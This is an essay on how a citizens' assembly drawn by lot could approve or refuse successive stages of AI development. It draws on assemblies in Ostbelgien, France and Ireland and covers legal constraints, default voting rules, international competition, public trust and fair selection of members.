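Ostbelgien's early assemblies often recommended measures that already existed to some degree or were too vague for parliament to turn into law. Organisers responded by encouraging members to explain their reasons more fully, so that politicians could act on the idea even if the wording didn't work. This is sensible for advice, but a company bound by a vague condition on its permission to develop AI would have good reason to interpret it in its own favour, so a milestone body would need people who could draft precisely.

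Frazier's People's AI Constitution Council would train its members for three months before their term began, about as long as British Columbia's learning phase and far longer than NICE's two days. But he doesn't specify the number of hours. Three months could mean about 33 hours, at one two-and-a-half-hour evening a week, or about 455 hours of full-time study. Thirty-three hours may be enough to follow an argument between experts, but probably not to notice that one of them has left something out. Full-time study would be far better, but many people couldn't leave their jobs for it, and it would add three months to the burden of serving.

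Members' knowledge would also go out of date. If the longest project an AI system can complete keeps doubling in length every four months, it will be 64 times longer by the end of the two-year term Frazier proposes. Much of what members learned in training about models' abilities would be wrong by then. They would need a shorter briefing at every milestone. Frazier's plan doesn't include one, but the federal testing office could provide it when it recalled the Council.

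Members' skill in questioning evidence should outlast their knowledge of particular models, provided they use it. In *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) compare the ability to deliberate to a muscle that grows with training and weakens without it. They also hypothesise that decisions are stronger when the process exercises this ability. If they are right, members who wait two years for a milestone may have lost the skills they gained in training. They could practise on old cases, for example by voting on only the evidence that OpenAI had about its Astra model on 7 August, then seeing what the tests showed by 1 September. Because the outcomes are known, organisers could also see whether members were anywhere near the 77% they need.

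AI tools could shorten the training. Chwalisz and colleagues approve of tools that turn dense documents into podcasts or videos, or sort members' questions for the experts, because members still do the thinking. They are wary of tools that weigh competing views for members or give them finished conclusions. Another reason for caution in a milestone vote is that the company that built the tool might be the one asking for permission.

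### What remains when members leave?

A permanent secretariat is the most obvious source of institutional memory, since someone has to know how to book facilitators, what members' expenses cover and why the last timetable failed. *Institutionalising Citizen Deliberation in Parliament* (Niessen and Reuchamps, 2020) describes a permanent secretary in Ostbelgien alongside the Council and the assemblies. Niessen and Reuchamps were among the 14 experts who worked on a proposal for the model over three days in 2018, so they know the design well but aren't neutral about it.

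The staff also gain influence over newcomers, often without trying to. They suggest the witnesses and write the first draft, and new members cannot tell which of the staff's habits are rules. At NICE, a committee of the institute's own board chose the questions. One remedy is to appoint the head of the secretariat for a fixed term, perhaps five years, which is longer than any cohort serves but too short for a career-long hold on the body. Members could also have the right to call witnesses the staff had not suggested, and an outside panel could check the witness list for balance.

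In *Can Citizen Participation Be Institutionalised?*, written for Luxembourg's parliament, El Herfi, Kies and Paulis (2025) compared eight European bodies and concluded that a system of institutionalised participation must be independent of both parliament and government. They suggest considering a permanent council of citizens to run it, which would put citizens as well as officials in charge of the process. But the council would accumulate inside knowledge of its own, and future assemblies would have to trust it.

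A written record is a cheaper, more modest option. The NICE Citizens Council's *Quality Adjusted Life Years (QALYs) and the severity of illness* (2008), a report on a three-day meeting, includes the question NICE asked, its briefing paper, the agenda, the speakers' biographies and the results of a tracking questionnaire. Years later, a new member could work out who had briefed the Council and what it had been asked to consider. A milestone body should also record the losing side's reasons and every forecast its witnesses made. At the next milestone, members could check which experts had been right, which is about the most useful thing they could know when choosing between them.

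Records can also constrain newcomers. A cohort that reads a careful explanation of why its predecessors approved the last stage may treat the question as settled, much as judges follow earlier rulings. Members could form their own views first by hearing the new evidence and discussing it before they read the old reasons.

Some former members could also stay on to follow up, as they do in the Brussels climate assembly. In Ostbelgien, the decree only required politicians to inform the Council in writing, but Velghe and colleagues report that the Council now regularly arranges informal meetings with ministers and that its representatives sit in on parliamentary committees. These contacts help politicians understand what the citizens meant, but they also let a few people speak for an assembly that has dissolved and can't correct them. If a follow-up committee met an AI company every month, the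 two might begin to settle disagreements privately before the next cohort heard of them. Publishing notes of each meeting would make this harder.

The technical office that tests the models would be the hardest to check. New members can tell when a secretary is steering a discussion, but few could tell whether the testers had tried hard enough to uncover a hidden ability. El Herfi and colleagues recommend scientific support that represents more than one point of view. For AI, members could choose a sample of the tests for a second team to repeat without seeing the first team's results. This would cost more, and the two teams might disagree, but members would learn how much the results depended on who did the testing.

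All of these forms of memory depend on the institution's survival. According to Atkinson and Sheard's *The public and patients*, NICE eventually abandoned its Council in favour of a programme called NICE Listens. A law creating a milestone body could require a national archive to keep copies of the body's records, so that a government that closed the body could not also erase what it had learned.

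### Could temporary members see secret evidence?

Some safety evidence would have to stay confidential, and the more often members change, the more people see it. In the imagined body, 100 people would leave each year, so after ten years about 1,000 former members would know things that companies wanted to keep from their competitors. A new jury of 400 every seven months would add nearly 700 people a year.

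Officials would want to limit access to secret documents to a small group, because each additional reader raises the risk of a leak. If each reader had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking a document, to use an invented figure, the chance of at least one leak would be about 1.5% with 15 readers, 14% with 150 and 33% with 400. If the group consisted of members with security clearance, it would also lose its knowledge quickly as their terms ended. If clearance took six months, a member with an 18-month term could use it for only twelve. Vetting could also exclude people with debts or relatives abroad, which would make the cleared members, who would have the most influence, less representative than the rest.

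In US criminal trials, jurors can see classified evidence without security clearance, and a judge can approve an unclassified summary to replace a secret document. A milestone body could also use summaries. The company would write each one, and a judge or independent examiner with access to the original would confirm that it left out nothing that might change a member's vote. The examiner would need technical help, so the body would still depend partly on experts.

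Clearance also gives its holders power over other members. If one of fifteen cleared members told the 135 without clearance, "I can't say why, but you should vote no," those members could not evaluate the advice. The cleared members could instead give written answers to a fixed list of questions, such as whether the testers had seen the whole model and whether any redacted result contradicted the summary. If they disagreed, the others should see how many had given each answer. A lottery could choose the cleared group, and a third of it could change at a time, so that newcomers always read the files alongside people who had seen the previous files.

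## What would follow if the body refused?

In the imagined August vote, 83 of the 150 members approved the next stage of development, seven short of the 90 needed, so no company could train a more capable system. The company that asked for approval would probably respond by applying again, lobbying the government to overrule the members, or moving its training to another country. The body's founders would have to prepare for all three responses before the first vote, and they would also need a rule for votes that neither side wins.

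### Who gains when the members can't decide?

Under a lapse rule, permission ends at each milestone unless the members renew it, while under a blocking rule, development continues unless they vote to stop it. If either decision takes 90 votes, the two rules give the same result whenever one side has 90. But when between 61 and 89 members are in favour, neither side has enough votes, so development stops under a lapse rule and continues under a blocking rule. The August vote would have stopped development under a lapse rule, but under a blocking rule development would have continued because only 67 members voted against it.

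If the public were evenly split and the lottery were a simple random draw, about 98% of 150-member bodies would fall in that middle range, with between 61 and 89 supporters. The choice of default would then settle nearly every vote before the members met. With a simple majority, the default would decide only 75–75 ties, which would happen about once in fifteen votes.

As in the imagined cycle, delay helps opponents under a lapse rule and the company under a blocking rule. Opponents could stay away so that too few members are present to vote, and the company could hand over its documents slowly. The remedy is to make delay hurt whoever causes it. Under a blocking rule, training could pause whenever the company missed a deadline for evidence. Under a lapse rule, the vote could have a fixed date, with substitutes replacing absent members.

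The founders might also allow a short extension, but extensions tend to be repeated. US federal agencies lose most of their authority to spend when their annual funding lapses, and Congress often avoids a shutdown by passing a temporary extension, then another. If a milestone body kept granting 30 days at a time, development would in practice continue unless the body voted to block it. Allowing one extension per milestone, only for training that had already started, would be harder to abuse.

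Whether development should stop or continue by default depends on how much harm each choice would do if it were wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each month of waiting does 1 unit of harm and each month of unapproved training carries some chance of doing 200. Stopping is the better default if that chance is above 0.5% a month. People who disagree about the danger will therefore disagree about the default too, and calling either default neutral won't settle it. The argument for stopping is that a company can usually restart a paused project, but nobody can undo a catastrophe. That argument is weaker if a rival abroad overtakes the company during the pause.

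### Could a company keep asking until it got a yes?

A company that can resubmit a refused request needs only one approval. If the request has a 20% chance of approval each time, the chance that at least one of five separate bodies approves it is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. In general, with probability *p* of approval at each attempt, the chance of at least one approval in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

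An unpopular request can win approval by luck. If 45% of the public would approve the next stage, and a lottery picks a new body of 100 people for each request, the bodies would have 45 members in favour on average, but some would have a majority in favour.

| Public support | Votes needed out of 100 | Chance that one body approves | Chance that at least one of five approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 51 | 13% | 51% |
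| 45% | 60 | 0.2% | 1% |
| 55% | 60 | 18% | 64% |
| 65% | 60 | 88% | Almost 100% |

With a simple majority, a company that asked five times would have about an even chance of getting permission for something most people opposed. Requiring 60 votes almost removes that risk, though a body could still happen to approve a stage with 55% support, as in the earlier example of fresh juries. The higher bar would also lead about one body in eight to refuse a stage that 65% of the public supported.

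These figures assume a simple random draw from the whole public and members whose views stay fixed, and neither assumption is quite true. Stratified selection would make the bodies a little more alike, so luck would matter slightly less. Hearing evidence changes people's minds, and members who hear the same persuasive witness may all shift together, which makes results less predictable than those in the table. If the people who accept invitations are keener on AI than those who decline, every body will lean the same way, and holding more votes won't correct for that.

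Repeated requests are less likely to succeed with a standing body whose terms are staggered. After the August refusal, a lottery would replace 50 of the 150 members. If 28 of those leaving had voted yes, 55 supporters would remain, and the company would need 35 of the 50 newcomers. With 55% of the public in favour, the chance of that is about 1 in 45, compared with the earlier 1 in 8 for a new jury of 150.

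A waiting period after each refusal would limit how often a company could ask again. A company with a 20% chance of approval each time would have a 93% chance of being approved within a year if it could ask every month, but 36% if it could ask only twice. The wait would slow the company down without making any single vote more reliable, and a rich company could afford to wait.

A better rule would let a company resubmit a refused request only with new evidence that might change the answer, such as a new way to detect hidden abilities or a successful repeat of a test that went wrong. The members would then have a reason to vote again, because they would be deciding a different question. Since the company produces most of the evidence, it might withhold a good result from the first hearing to guarantee itself a second. To prevent this, it would have to disclose all its test results at the start,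 and a few members of the body that refused could judge whether the later evidence was really new.

If a company asked again without new evidence, the new votes could be added to the earlier ones. A second body of 100 would approve only if the company had a majority of all 200 votes cast so far, a third only if it had a majority of 300, and so on. With 45% public support, this would cut the chance of an approval within five attempts from 51% to about 17%. Adding the votes would be unfair to a company that had fixed the problem, because members who judged the old system would still outvote those who had seen the new one.

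If companies may reopen a refusal when they have new evidence, citizens who find evidence of danger should be able to reopen an approval without waiting for the next milestone.

### Could a refusal have legal force?

Belgium's constitution provides that all powers come from the nation and must be exercised as the constitution sets out. According to a note from the Parlement francophone bruxellois (2023), the French-speaking parliament of Brussels, this means that its mixed committees cannot let citizens exercise legislative power unless the constitution changes first. It is less clear where legislative power begins. The Council of State, which advises on draft laws, set out several criteria, all of which must be met, in an opinion of December 2020. The Parlement francophone bruxellois also heard the constitutional lawyer Céline Romainville on whether citizens drawn by lot could have a full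 vote in the committees. At the federal level, a bill in the Belgian Chamber of Representatives was meant to create the legal basis for mixed committees and citizens' panels chosen by lot. Under the coalition agreement behind the bill, these bodies would make recommendations.

Verfassungsblog's *Lessons from the French Citizens’ Climate Convention* (2021) points out that in France, parliament alone "votes the law" under Article 24 of the constitution. Article 3 adds that no section of the people may claim the exercise of national sovereignty for itself, which may be hard to reconcile with a binding refusal by a group of 150 citizens.

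But a decision to license one stage of training is not a law. Unelected regulators already decide whether a reactor may operate or a drug may go on sale, under rules that parliament has written. The French Constitutional Council has even accepted that independent authorities may make rules of limited scope and content. A milestone body might therefore stand a better chance in court as a licensing authority with members chosen by lot than as a small legislature. Its lawyers would want parliament to define the milestones and the grounds for refusal, which would leave the members less freedom.

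The obstacle in the United States is the Constitution's Appointments Clause, which lets the president appoint senior officials with the Senate's consent. It also lets Congress give the president, the courts or the heads of departments the power to appoint lesser ones. It does not mention lotteries. In *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), the Supreme Court treated people as officers under the clause if they held a continuing position and exercised significant authority. A member who served for eighteen months and could help halt a project worth billions would probably count as an officer.

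A cabinet secretary could formally appoint whoever the lottery picked. But in *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Supreme Court held that patent judges appointed by a department head could not make final decisions, and made their decisions reviewable by a Senate-confirmed official. By the same reasoning, a senior official would have to be able to reverse the standing body's refusal. A new jury for each milestone has a stronger case for making final decisions, because its members, like trial jurors, would hold no continuing position. Nobody has tested that argument for a jury with this much power. American law might therefore favour Bouricius's design over the standing body.

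The limits on delegation are looser. Congress must give anyone who uses its power an "intelligible principle" to follow, and the Court has struck down only two statutes for lacking one, both in 1935. It has accepted standards as broad as the public interest. A law that let members decide whether development should continue, with no standard to apply, would run an unnecessary risk of being struck down. The Court has been stricter about giving power to private people, and in *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936) it rejected a law that let some coal producers set terms for the rest. The members should therefore hold public office, take an oath and follow rules on conflicts of interest.

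#### Levers that don't need a binding vote

Parliament could also make the lapse of authorization binding but keep the members' vote advisory. A statute would ban training beyond each milestone until parliament passed a new authorization, and would require the citizens' body to give a public verdict before parliament voted. Parliament would give up no power, so the objections in Belgium and France would mostly no longer apply. If the citizens said no, politicians who wanted development to continue would have to overrule them openly. In the US Senate, that would usually take 60 of 100 votes.

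This is the strongest of the weaker designs, and a later parliament could still repeal it. The others compare as follows.

| Lever | What a refusal would do | How development could continue |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Stop the government from buying the new model | The company sells to everyone else |
| Duty to reply | Make ministers publish their reasons for disagreeing | Ministers publish them and carry on |
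| Parliamentary override | Stop development until parliament votes | The governing majority overrules the members |
| Statutory lapse with advisory vote | Put the members' objections before parliament | Parliament renews permission anyway |

Frazier would use government procurement, which affects only companies that want the contracts. Requiring ministers to reply puts little political pressure on them when most voters aren't paying attention.

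An override is more useful if it takes time. The British House of Lords can delay most bills for about a year, after which the House of Commons can pass them without its consent. A citizens' refusal could have the same effect, giving opponents a year to persuade the public. If the size of the projects AI can complete doubles every four months, it would otherwise grow eightfold in that year, so even a temporary refusal would be substantial. In the US, an override would need a full law signed by the president or passed over a veto, because the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can't reverse an executive decision by a vote of one chamber.

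### What happened to France's promise

French president Emmanuel Macron announced the climate convention in April 2019, after months of Yellow Vest protests that a planned carbon tax rise had helped set off. He promised that its measures would go "without filter" to a referendum, to parliament or to the government. But according to Verfassungsblog, the prime minister's mission letter committed the government only to responding publicly.

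The 150 members took the larger promise seriously. Thirty researchers observed the sessions, and Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues (2022), in *"Co-construction" in deliberative democracy*, describe how a legal committee turned the members' proposals into draft laws so the proposals could go forward unchanged. The researchers knew of no other citizens' assembly that had this kind of legal help. The process cost 6.7 million euros.

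A week after the final session, Macron accepted 146 of the 149 proposals, vetoing a 4% tax on dividends, a lower speed limit on motorways, and a change to the preamble of the constitution. Courant (2021), who also observed the sessions, reports in *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens’ Convention for Climate* that many of the accepted proposals were then weakened or dropped in negotiations between ministers, lobbyists and citizens. He counted 10% of the recommendations as accepted without modification, 37% as modified or watered down and 53% as rejected. The climate bill left out a ban on advertising polluting products and a tax on heavy vehicles, among others. When critics reminded Macron of his promise, he answered that something 150 citizens had written was not the Bible or the Koran.

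The members had also proposed adding the protection of the environment to Article 1 of the constitution, and Macron agreed to a referendum on it. Both chambers of parliament first had to approve the same text. Senators objected to the word "guarantees", which they thought would oblige the state to achieve results, and in July 2021 the government dropped the plan.

A later study had a more favorable result. In *Policy Impact of the French Citizens’ Convention for the Climate* (2025), Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith found that the government had implemented 51% of the recommendations in modified form, but only 20% as written. Four more years had passed, and the two studies may have distinguished "modified" from "rejected" differently. Several of the proposals had not been part of the political debate before the convention took them up, so the members did more than endorse existing plans.

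For a milestone body, which kinds of proposals did well matters more than how many did. Averchenkova and colleagues found that the government preferred recommendations based on incentives to those based on regulation, and responded better to detailed ones. A refusal to allow further training is a prohibition and offers no incentive. Members could at least make it detailed by stating what the company would have to show to change their minds.

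In February 2021 the government invited the members back to grade its response out of ten. They gave an average of 3.3 for its follow-up and 2.5 for how far its decisions would achieve the convention's goal, a 40% cut in emissions by 2030 in a spirit of social justice. The grades were partly a protest. Giraudet and colleagues noticed that about 20 ballots gave zero on many measures, regardless of how well the government had done on each. Without 20 zeros among the 96 valid votes, the average for follow-up would have been about 4.2, still a failing grade. The members were also judging a bill that parliament had not yet debated. They gave citizens' assemblies in general 7.6, so they seem to have blamed the government rather than the method.

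The researchers recommend that a government commit clearly, in advance, to how it will follow up. For AI, what happens by default may matter more. Each proposal from the French climate convention needed a minister or a parliamentary majority to act, and it failed when they did nothing. Under a lapse rule, a refusal needs nobody to act, because development has already stopped. Under a blocking rule with an advisory vote, the members, like the climate convention, would have to ask a reluctant government to act.

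A government could still evade a refusal, for example by announcing that it accepted the decision and then classifying the next training run as safety research.

### What if other countries carry on?

A refusal would bind only the activities and companies that the law covers. If the law covers training inside the country, a company can rent a data centre abroad. If it covers every company based in the country, wherever it trains, the founders can start a new one elsewhere. If it bans the sale of any model trained past the refused milestone, a foreign developer loses one market but can still build the system, and a dangerous system could do damage abroad without being sold in that country. Together, these three rules would close most of the gaps for a country with a large market and its own leading companies. Moving would also be difficult, because a developer would have to find power, chips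 and a government willing to host it, and persuade its researchers to go. A refusal in a country with no leading developer, such as Belgium, would have little effect elsewhere.

Rival states are a bigger problem than runaway companies. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, estimates that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence, so they have no motive to understate what a lone pause would achieve. Six months could still be long enough to finish a round of safety tests. The estimate would be too low if Chinese developers depend on copying American models, and too high if a pause sent American investors and engineers to Chinese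 companies.

Neither the US nor the Chinese government has shown much interest in stopping. In September 2026 Donald Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. After his summit with Xi Jinping that month, the US announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). These are agreements to talk and do not limit training.

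Scher and colleagues have written the full text of a treaty under which a coalition led by the US and China would ban any training run that used more than 10^24 operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The limit is strict, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. Those chips cost about $500,000 in total in 2025. Inspectors, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers would look for hidden chips. Countries that broke the rules would face sanctions and, if those failed, stronger measures to disrupt their projects.

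The treaty would also restrict research, which its designers say is normally a bad idea. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability threefold every year. At that rate, a system that once took 10^24 operations to train would take about 1.2 × 10^22 after four years, barely above the level that needs no approval. A national refusal that stopped large training runs but left research alone would weaken each year in the same way, and the first system trained after permission returned might be a much bigger step than the one the members had refused.

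The public has no formal role in this plan. The US and China would be the first members of the council that runs it, and the suggested conditions for lifting the ban include years of success in alignment research and strong controls on misuse. A citizens' vote could be added as a further condition. Refusing would then put a country at much less of a disadvantage, because its rivals would also remain bound by the ban. But the vote would have to be free in both countries. In 2005 officials in the Chinese township of Zeguo let a random sample of residents rank public works projects, which is a much smaller power than a veto over a national priority.

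Without a treaty, members could make their refusal conditional, so that it ended if inspectors or intelligence agencies found that a rival had passed the milestone. In the earlier stag-hunt example, a country had to be at least 75% sure that its rival would slow down, because slowing down alone got it nothing. Suppose a conditional refusal lets a country whose rival races resume after losing a few months and still get 2.5, compared with 3 for racing from the start. Slowing down is then worthwhile if the chance that the rival also slows down is above one in three.

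This helps only if somebody detects the rival's progress in time. It also gives companies that want to resume, and officials who agree with them, a reason to exaggerate that progress. The members would need to hear the evidence themselves before the refusal ended, and some of it would come from intelligence agencies that could not reveal their sources.

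## Why would people who were not chosen trust the result?

A government could easily overrule a refusal if the public had no respect for the members who voted for it. An approval also needs public support to count as the "strong public buy-in" that the *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for. In the imagined March vote, 97 of 150 members approved the next stage of development. In a country of 50 million adults, those 97 would be about one adult in 500,000.

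If the lottery produced a fair sample, those 97 votes would suggest that between 57% and 72% of the public would have approved after hearing the same evidence. But almost nobody else heard it, and a majority could still oppose the decision when training resumed. The vote therefore amounts to buy-in only if outsiders have a reason to accept the members' judgement in place of their own.

### Is it blind deference?

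Cristina Lafont thinks people who were not chosen have no reason to trust the result, and calls accepting it anyway "blind deference". *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (2020), her reply to critics of her book *Democracy without Shortcuts*, explains that you defer blindly if you have no reason to expect the people deciding to choose what you would have chosen after thinking the question through with the relevant information. Her example is a voter who picks a candidate by tossing a coin. The voter may know a lot about policy, and nobody forced her to use the coin, but she can't expect the winner to share her values.

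Few people can assess a drug trial, but by Lafont's standard they aren't deferring blindly if they have some reason to think the assessor shares their goals. Someone who votes for a party because of its priorities has such a reason. Outsiders know only that a lottery picked the 150 members, which doesn't give them one.

Lafont thinks this matters more in politics than in science because political decisions are imposed by force. Scientists can ignore a discredited view, but a majority can't ignore people who have an equal right to make the law. She imagines a mother who forbids her son to text while driving. Even if the mother is certain that he is wrong, she owes him reasons that respond to what he thinks.

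None of this justifies leaving the decision to AI companies. According to *Juridicocratic Shortcuts to the Long Participatory Road of Democracy?*, Lafont also rejects blind deference to experts and to majorities. The public has even less reason to expect company executives to share its priorities. Lafont would use assemblies to inform public debate and leave the decisions to institutions that citizens can influence.

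Robert Goodin, one of Lafont's critics, describes a citizen who accepts a mathematical proof that, under certain conditions, majority rule gives people their way more often than any other rule. Lafont agrees that this citizen isn't deferring blindly, since the citizen has a reason to expect to agree with the result. A similar argument could work for a milestone body. If 70% of informed people would approve a stage, an outsider who doesn't know what she would conclude herself has a 70% chance of agreeing with an approval. But the argument doesn't help someone who already knows that her values are unusual. Someone who believes that nobody should ever build a mind more capable than ours can expect the members to outvote her every time.

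Jane Mansbridge argues that deference isn't blind if citizens have authorized the body and can withdraw their permission. Lafont replies that people who handed all decisions to a dictator would not be living in a democracy just because they could change their minds later. The comparison is harsh on a body that has a single power and that parliament could abolish. Still, it shows why a referendum to create the body would not satisfy Lafont, since voters might approve of the institution and have no reason to expect that they would agree with its later decisions.

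Other critics see assemblies as trusted advisers. *Democracy without Shortcuts*, a summary of the debate with the same title as Lafont's book, includes André Bächtiger and Saskia Goldberg's point that people can trust an assembly's recommendations without having taken part. How much they trust them depends on the issue and how strongly they feel about it. This works well for advice, which people can ignore if they don't trust it, but a binding refusal also applies to people who don't trust the members.

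Openness might help more. *Democracy Without Shortcuts, A Critique. #2* (2024), a blog post in favour of lotteries, suggests pairing a chamber chosen by lot with an elected one, so the public could examine each bill as it passed between them. This would address secrecy, which is only part of Lafont's complaint. An open agenda, with petitions of the kind Landemore proposes, would come closer to answering the rest. If the members had to answer the most common petitions in writing, people on the losing side would at least get the kind of reasons that the mother owes her son.

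### What outsiders think when they lose

Researchers have also measured whether outsiders accept such decisions, usually by showing people different versions of an invented decision and comparing their reactions. Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022), in *Scaling Up?*, surveyed 1,309 Irish citizens in the winter of 2020–21. They first asked whether Ireland should replace most welfare benefits with a basic income of €200 a week for every adult. Each respondent then read that the decision had gone against them, a design chosen because people who get what they want tend to call any process fair.

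The versions varied in whether parliament or a referendum decided, whether a citizens' assembly had advised first, and whether the decision followed that advice. Respondents rated from 0 to 10 how fair the process was and how willing they were to accept the decision. The averages below come from the study's regression results.

| Who decided, and what respondents rated | No assembly | Decision followed the assembly | Decision went against the assembly |
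|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament: fairness | 4.7 | 5.9 | 5.0 |
| Parliament: acceptance | 5.5 | 6.3 | 5.6 |
| Referendum: fairness | 6.3 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Referendum: acceptance | 6.8 | 7.1 | 7.0 |

Respondents rated the process 1.2 points fairer when an assembly and parliament both decided against them than when parliament alone did. That is a sizeable improvement, but a referendum without an assembly raised ratings more, perhaps because people mind losing less when they had a vote. The assembly mostly raised ratings among people with little trust in politicians, which is encouraging because an ordinary government decision on AI would be least likely to satisfy them.

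When parliament overruled the assembly, ratings were close to those given when there was no assembly. Van Dijk and Lefevere (2022), in *Can the use of minipublics backfire?*, found a worse result in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. In the summer of 2020, they showed 3,102 people mock newspaper articles about how the government had decided to spend €10 million on transport. In some versions, the government had asked 50 citizens drawn by lot to recommend two measures.

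When the government adopted both recommendations, respondents rated the process 0.64 points fairer on a seven-point scale than when it had decided alone. When it adopted neither, they rated the process 0.64 points less fair and trusted the government 0.24 points less. Even adopting one of the two seemed to leave the government worse off than if it had never asked. Partial adoption is common. The OECD found that about half of 55 assemblies had only some of their recommendations carried out.

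The two studies' results may differ because of who lost. In the Irish story, whenever the assembly was overruled, it had taken the respondent's side, which may have softened the defeat. In the Flemish one, the government rejected advice it had asked for, which readers may have seen as bad faith. Either way, a government that consulted citizens on an AI milestone and then ignored them could expect no credit for asking, and it might lose some trust. But losing a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale would hardly deter a government with billions in investment at stake.

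Neither experiment included an assembly with the final say, and both concerned familiar subjects. In surveys across three countries, people were very reluctant to give assemblies independent power, and most wanted them to work alongside parliament. Binding votes on AI would therefore start with less public support than the experiments suggest. Participants in the experiments also only read about decisions that went against them, and someone whose employer moved abroad after an assembly refused approval might be less willing to accept the result.

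Good design may not win people's trust. Már and Gastil (2021) found that voters were on average unsure about citizens' panels or inclined to distrust them, and that learning how the panels worked did not raise their trust. One result suggested that hearing about balanced testimony from partisans on both sides even lowered it. Organisers should keep balanced testimony anyway, because it is one of the main protections against steering the members and its main purpose is to improve the decision.

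Már and Gastil also found that the panels changed voters' minds and improved their knowledge more than an ordinary voter pamphlet did, largely regardless of whether voters trusted the panels. This and the Irish results make a good case for having an assembly publish its reasons and then holding a referendum. Few countries would want a referendum every seven months, so they might be better kept for unusually large steps, or for cases where parliament wanted to override a refusal.

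Members are easier to satisfy than people who were not chosen. The National Civic League's *Why Even the “Losers” Embraced the Outcome*, an article about research on one citizens' assembly, describes members who accepted a result they had opposed. The 53 members who voted no in March would have put their objections to the company and heard its answers, but millions of others who agreed with them would have seen only the result.

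### Whom do people trust to govern AI?

Rose reported in June 2026 that nearly eight in ten Americans think it is urgent for the government to pursue AI regulation. In one survey, Americans trusted independent experts more than the federal government or industry to set the limits. Democrats and independents trusted the government significantly less, which Rose thinks is probably because Republicans controlled Washington. If so, trust in a milestone body might also depend on which party created it. Creating it through a law with votes from both parties would help, and so would a lottery that neither party could influence.

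These figures don't show how people would rank fellow citizens against experts. Most respondents in the poll behind the Statement wanted to wait for scientists to agree, so many people may care more about the scientists' verdict than the citizens'. Members could add to public confidence by showing that people without careers in AI had questioned those scientists.

Rose also cites Audrey Tang's account of Taiwan, where trust in the government rose from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020 after it began using digital tools to consult the public. But protesters occupied Taiwan's parliament in 2014, a new party took power in 2016, and in 2020 the government won praise for its response to Covid. Consultation may have contributed, but nobody can tell how much from those two figures.

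### Who ends up in the room?

Only 3% of the people invited to the G1000, a Belgian citizens' summit in 2011, agreed to come, and 30% of those selected then failed to appear. For British Columbia's assembly, 7% accepted. Those who accept are not typical. Lisbon's assembly had no stratified selection, and its members were more likely than other residents to have white-collar jobs and more education, much like elected officials, according to *Who Participates in Deliberative Democracy (and Does it Matter)?*

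Stratified selection corrects for this with quotas, but a computer program that must meet them can't give every volunteer the same chance. Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, study how a program should distribute the chances of selection within the quotas. As an invented example, suppose that 205 people volunteer for 20 seats, and the organisers want half the members to be under 45 and half to be graduates. The volunteers include 100 younger graduates, 50 older graduates, 50 younger people without degrees, and only 5 older people without degrees. To meet both quotas, the group must contain as many younger graduates as older non-graduates, so it can have at most five of each.

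| Rule for the lottery | Chance for each older non-graduate | Chance for each younger graduate | Chance for everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the lowest chance as far as possible | 100% | 5% | 10% |
| Keep the highest chance as low as possible | 18% | 0.9% | 18% |
| Balance the two | 44% | 2.2% | 16% |

Raising the lowest chance of selection is the fairest rule for the younger graduates, but it rewards lying. A younger graduate who pretended to be an older person without a degree would raise her chance from 5% to 100%. If the program instead keeps the highest chance low, the same lie would give her only an 18% chance, but honest younger graduates would have almost none. In real cases, keeping the highest chance low often leaves many people with no chance at all.

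Baharav and Flanigan's compromise, Goldilocks, chooses the lottery with the smallest sum of two ratios, the highest chance of selection divided by the average and the average divided by the lowest. In the example, the liar would still have about a 40% chance of being selected. On data from real assemblies, however, Goldilocks came close to the best possible result on both fairness and resistance to lying. A larger pool of volunteers also reduces the gain from lying.

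Organisers can check a person's date of birth, and usually their degree, but not their opinions. If they balanced the group by attitude to AI development, an AI company's supporters could claim to be opponents and take seats meant for real opponents. The published figures would still show a balanced body.

An assembly balanced only on age and education can still have a large bias. Suppose the public is evenly split on the next stage of development, and in every age and education group 8% of supporters accept an invitation, compared with 5% of opponents, perhaps because the opponents expect the process to be rigged. About 62% of the volunteers would then be supporters. A 150-member assembly drawn from them to match the population perfectly on age and education would have about 92 supporters, enough to approve the stage if the hearings changed nobody's mind.

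Outsiders see an assembly's decisions as less fair when they are told that its members are unrepresentative. In 2022, researchers described hypothetical assemblies to Irish adults. An assembly that mirrored the population made an unwelcome decision seem considerably fairer. That gain roughly halved if graduates, or people who had initially disagreed with the respondent, were overrepresented by 5 percentage points. It disappeared if people who had disagreed were overrepresented by 20 points. A milestone body should therefore publish how its members' initial views compared with the public's, and ideally run a short survey of people who decline invitations to learn theirs.

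A public draw can at least prove that nobody picked the members by hand. The program produces a list of, say, 1,000 possible groups that all meet the quotas. The organisers publish the list without names, then draw one group live, as in a televised lottery. Any volunteer can work out their chance of being chosen by counting the groups they appear in. Baharav and Flanigan found that this barely reduces fairness.

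### How could someone steer the members?

Someone who can't influence the lottery could still influence what the members hear. The secretariat chooses many of the witnesses, and facilitators have a less visible influence through the notes they take. If two people at a table want to stop AI development altogether and six want stricter testing, a facilitator who writes "members want stricter testing" removes an option from the discussion, perhaps while only trying to be concise. The organisers could move facilitators to a different table at each session and let members correct the notes before anyone combines them.

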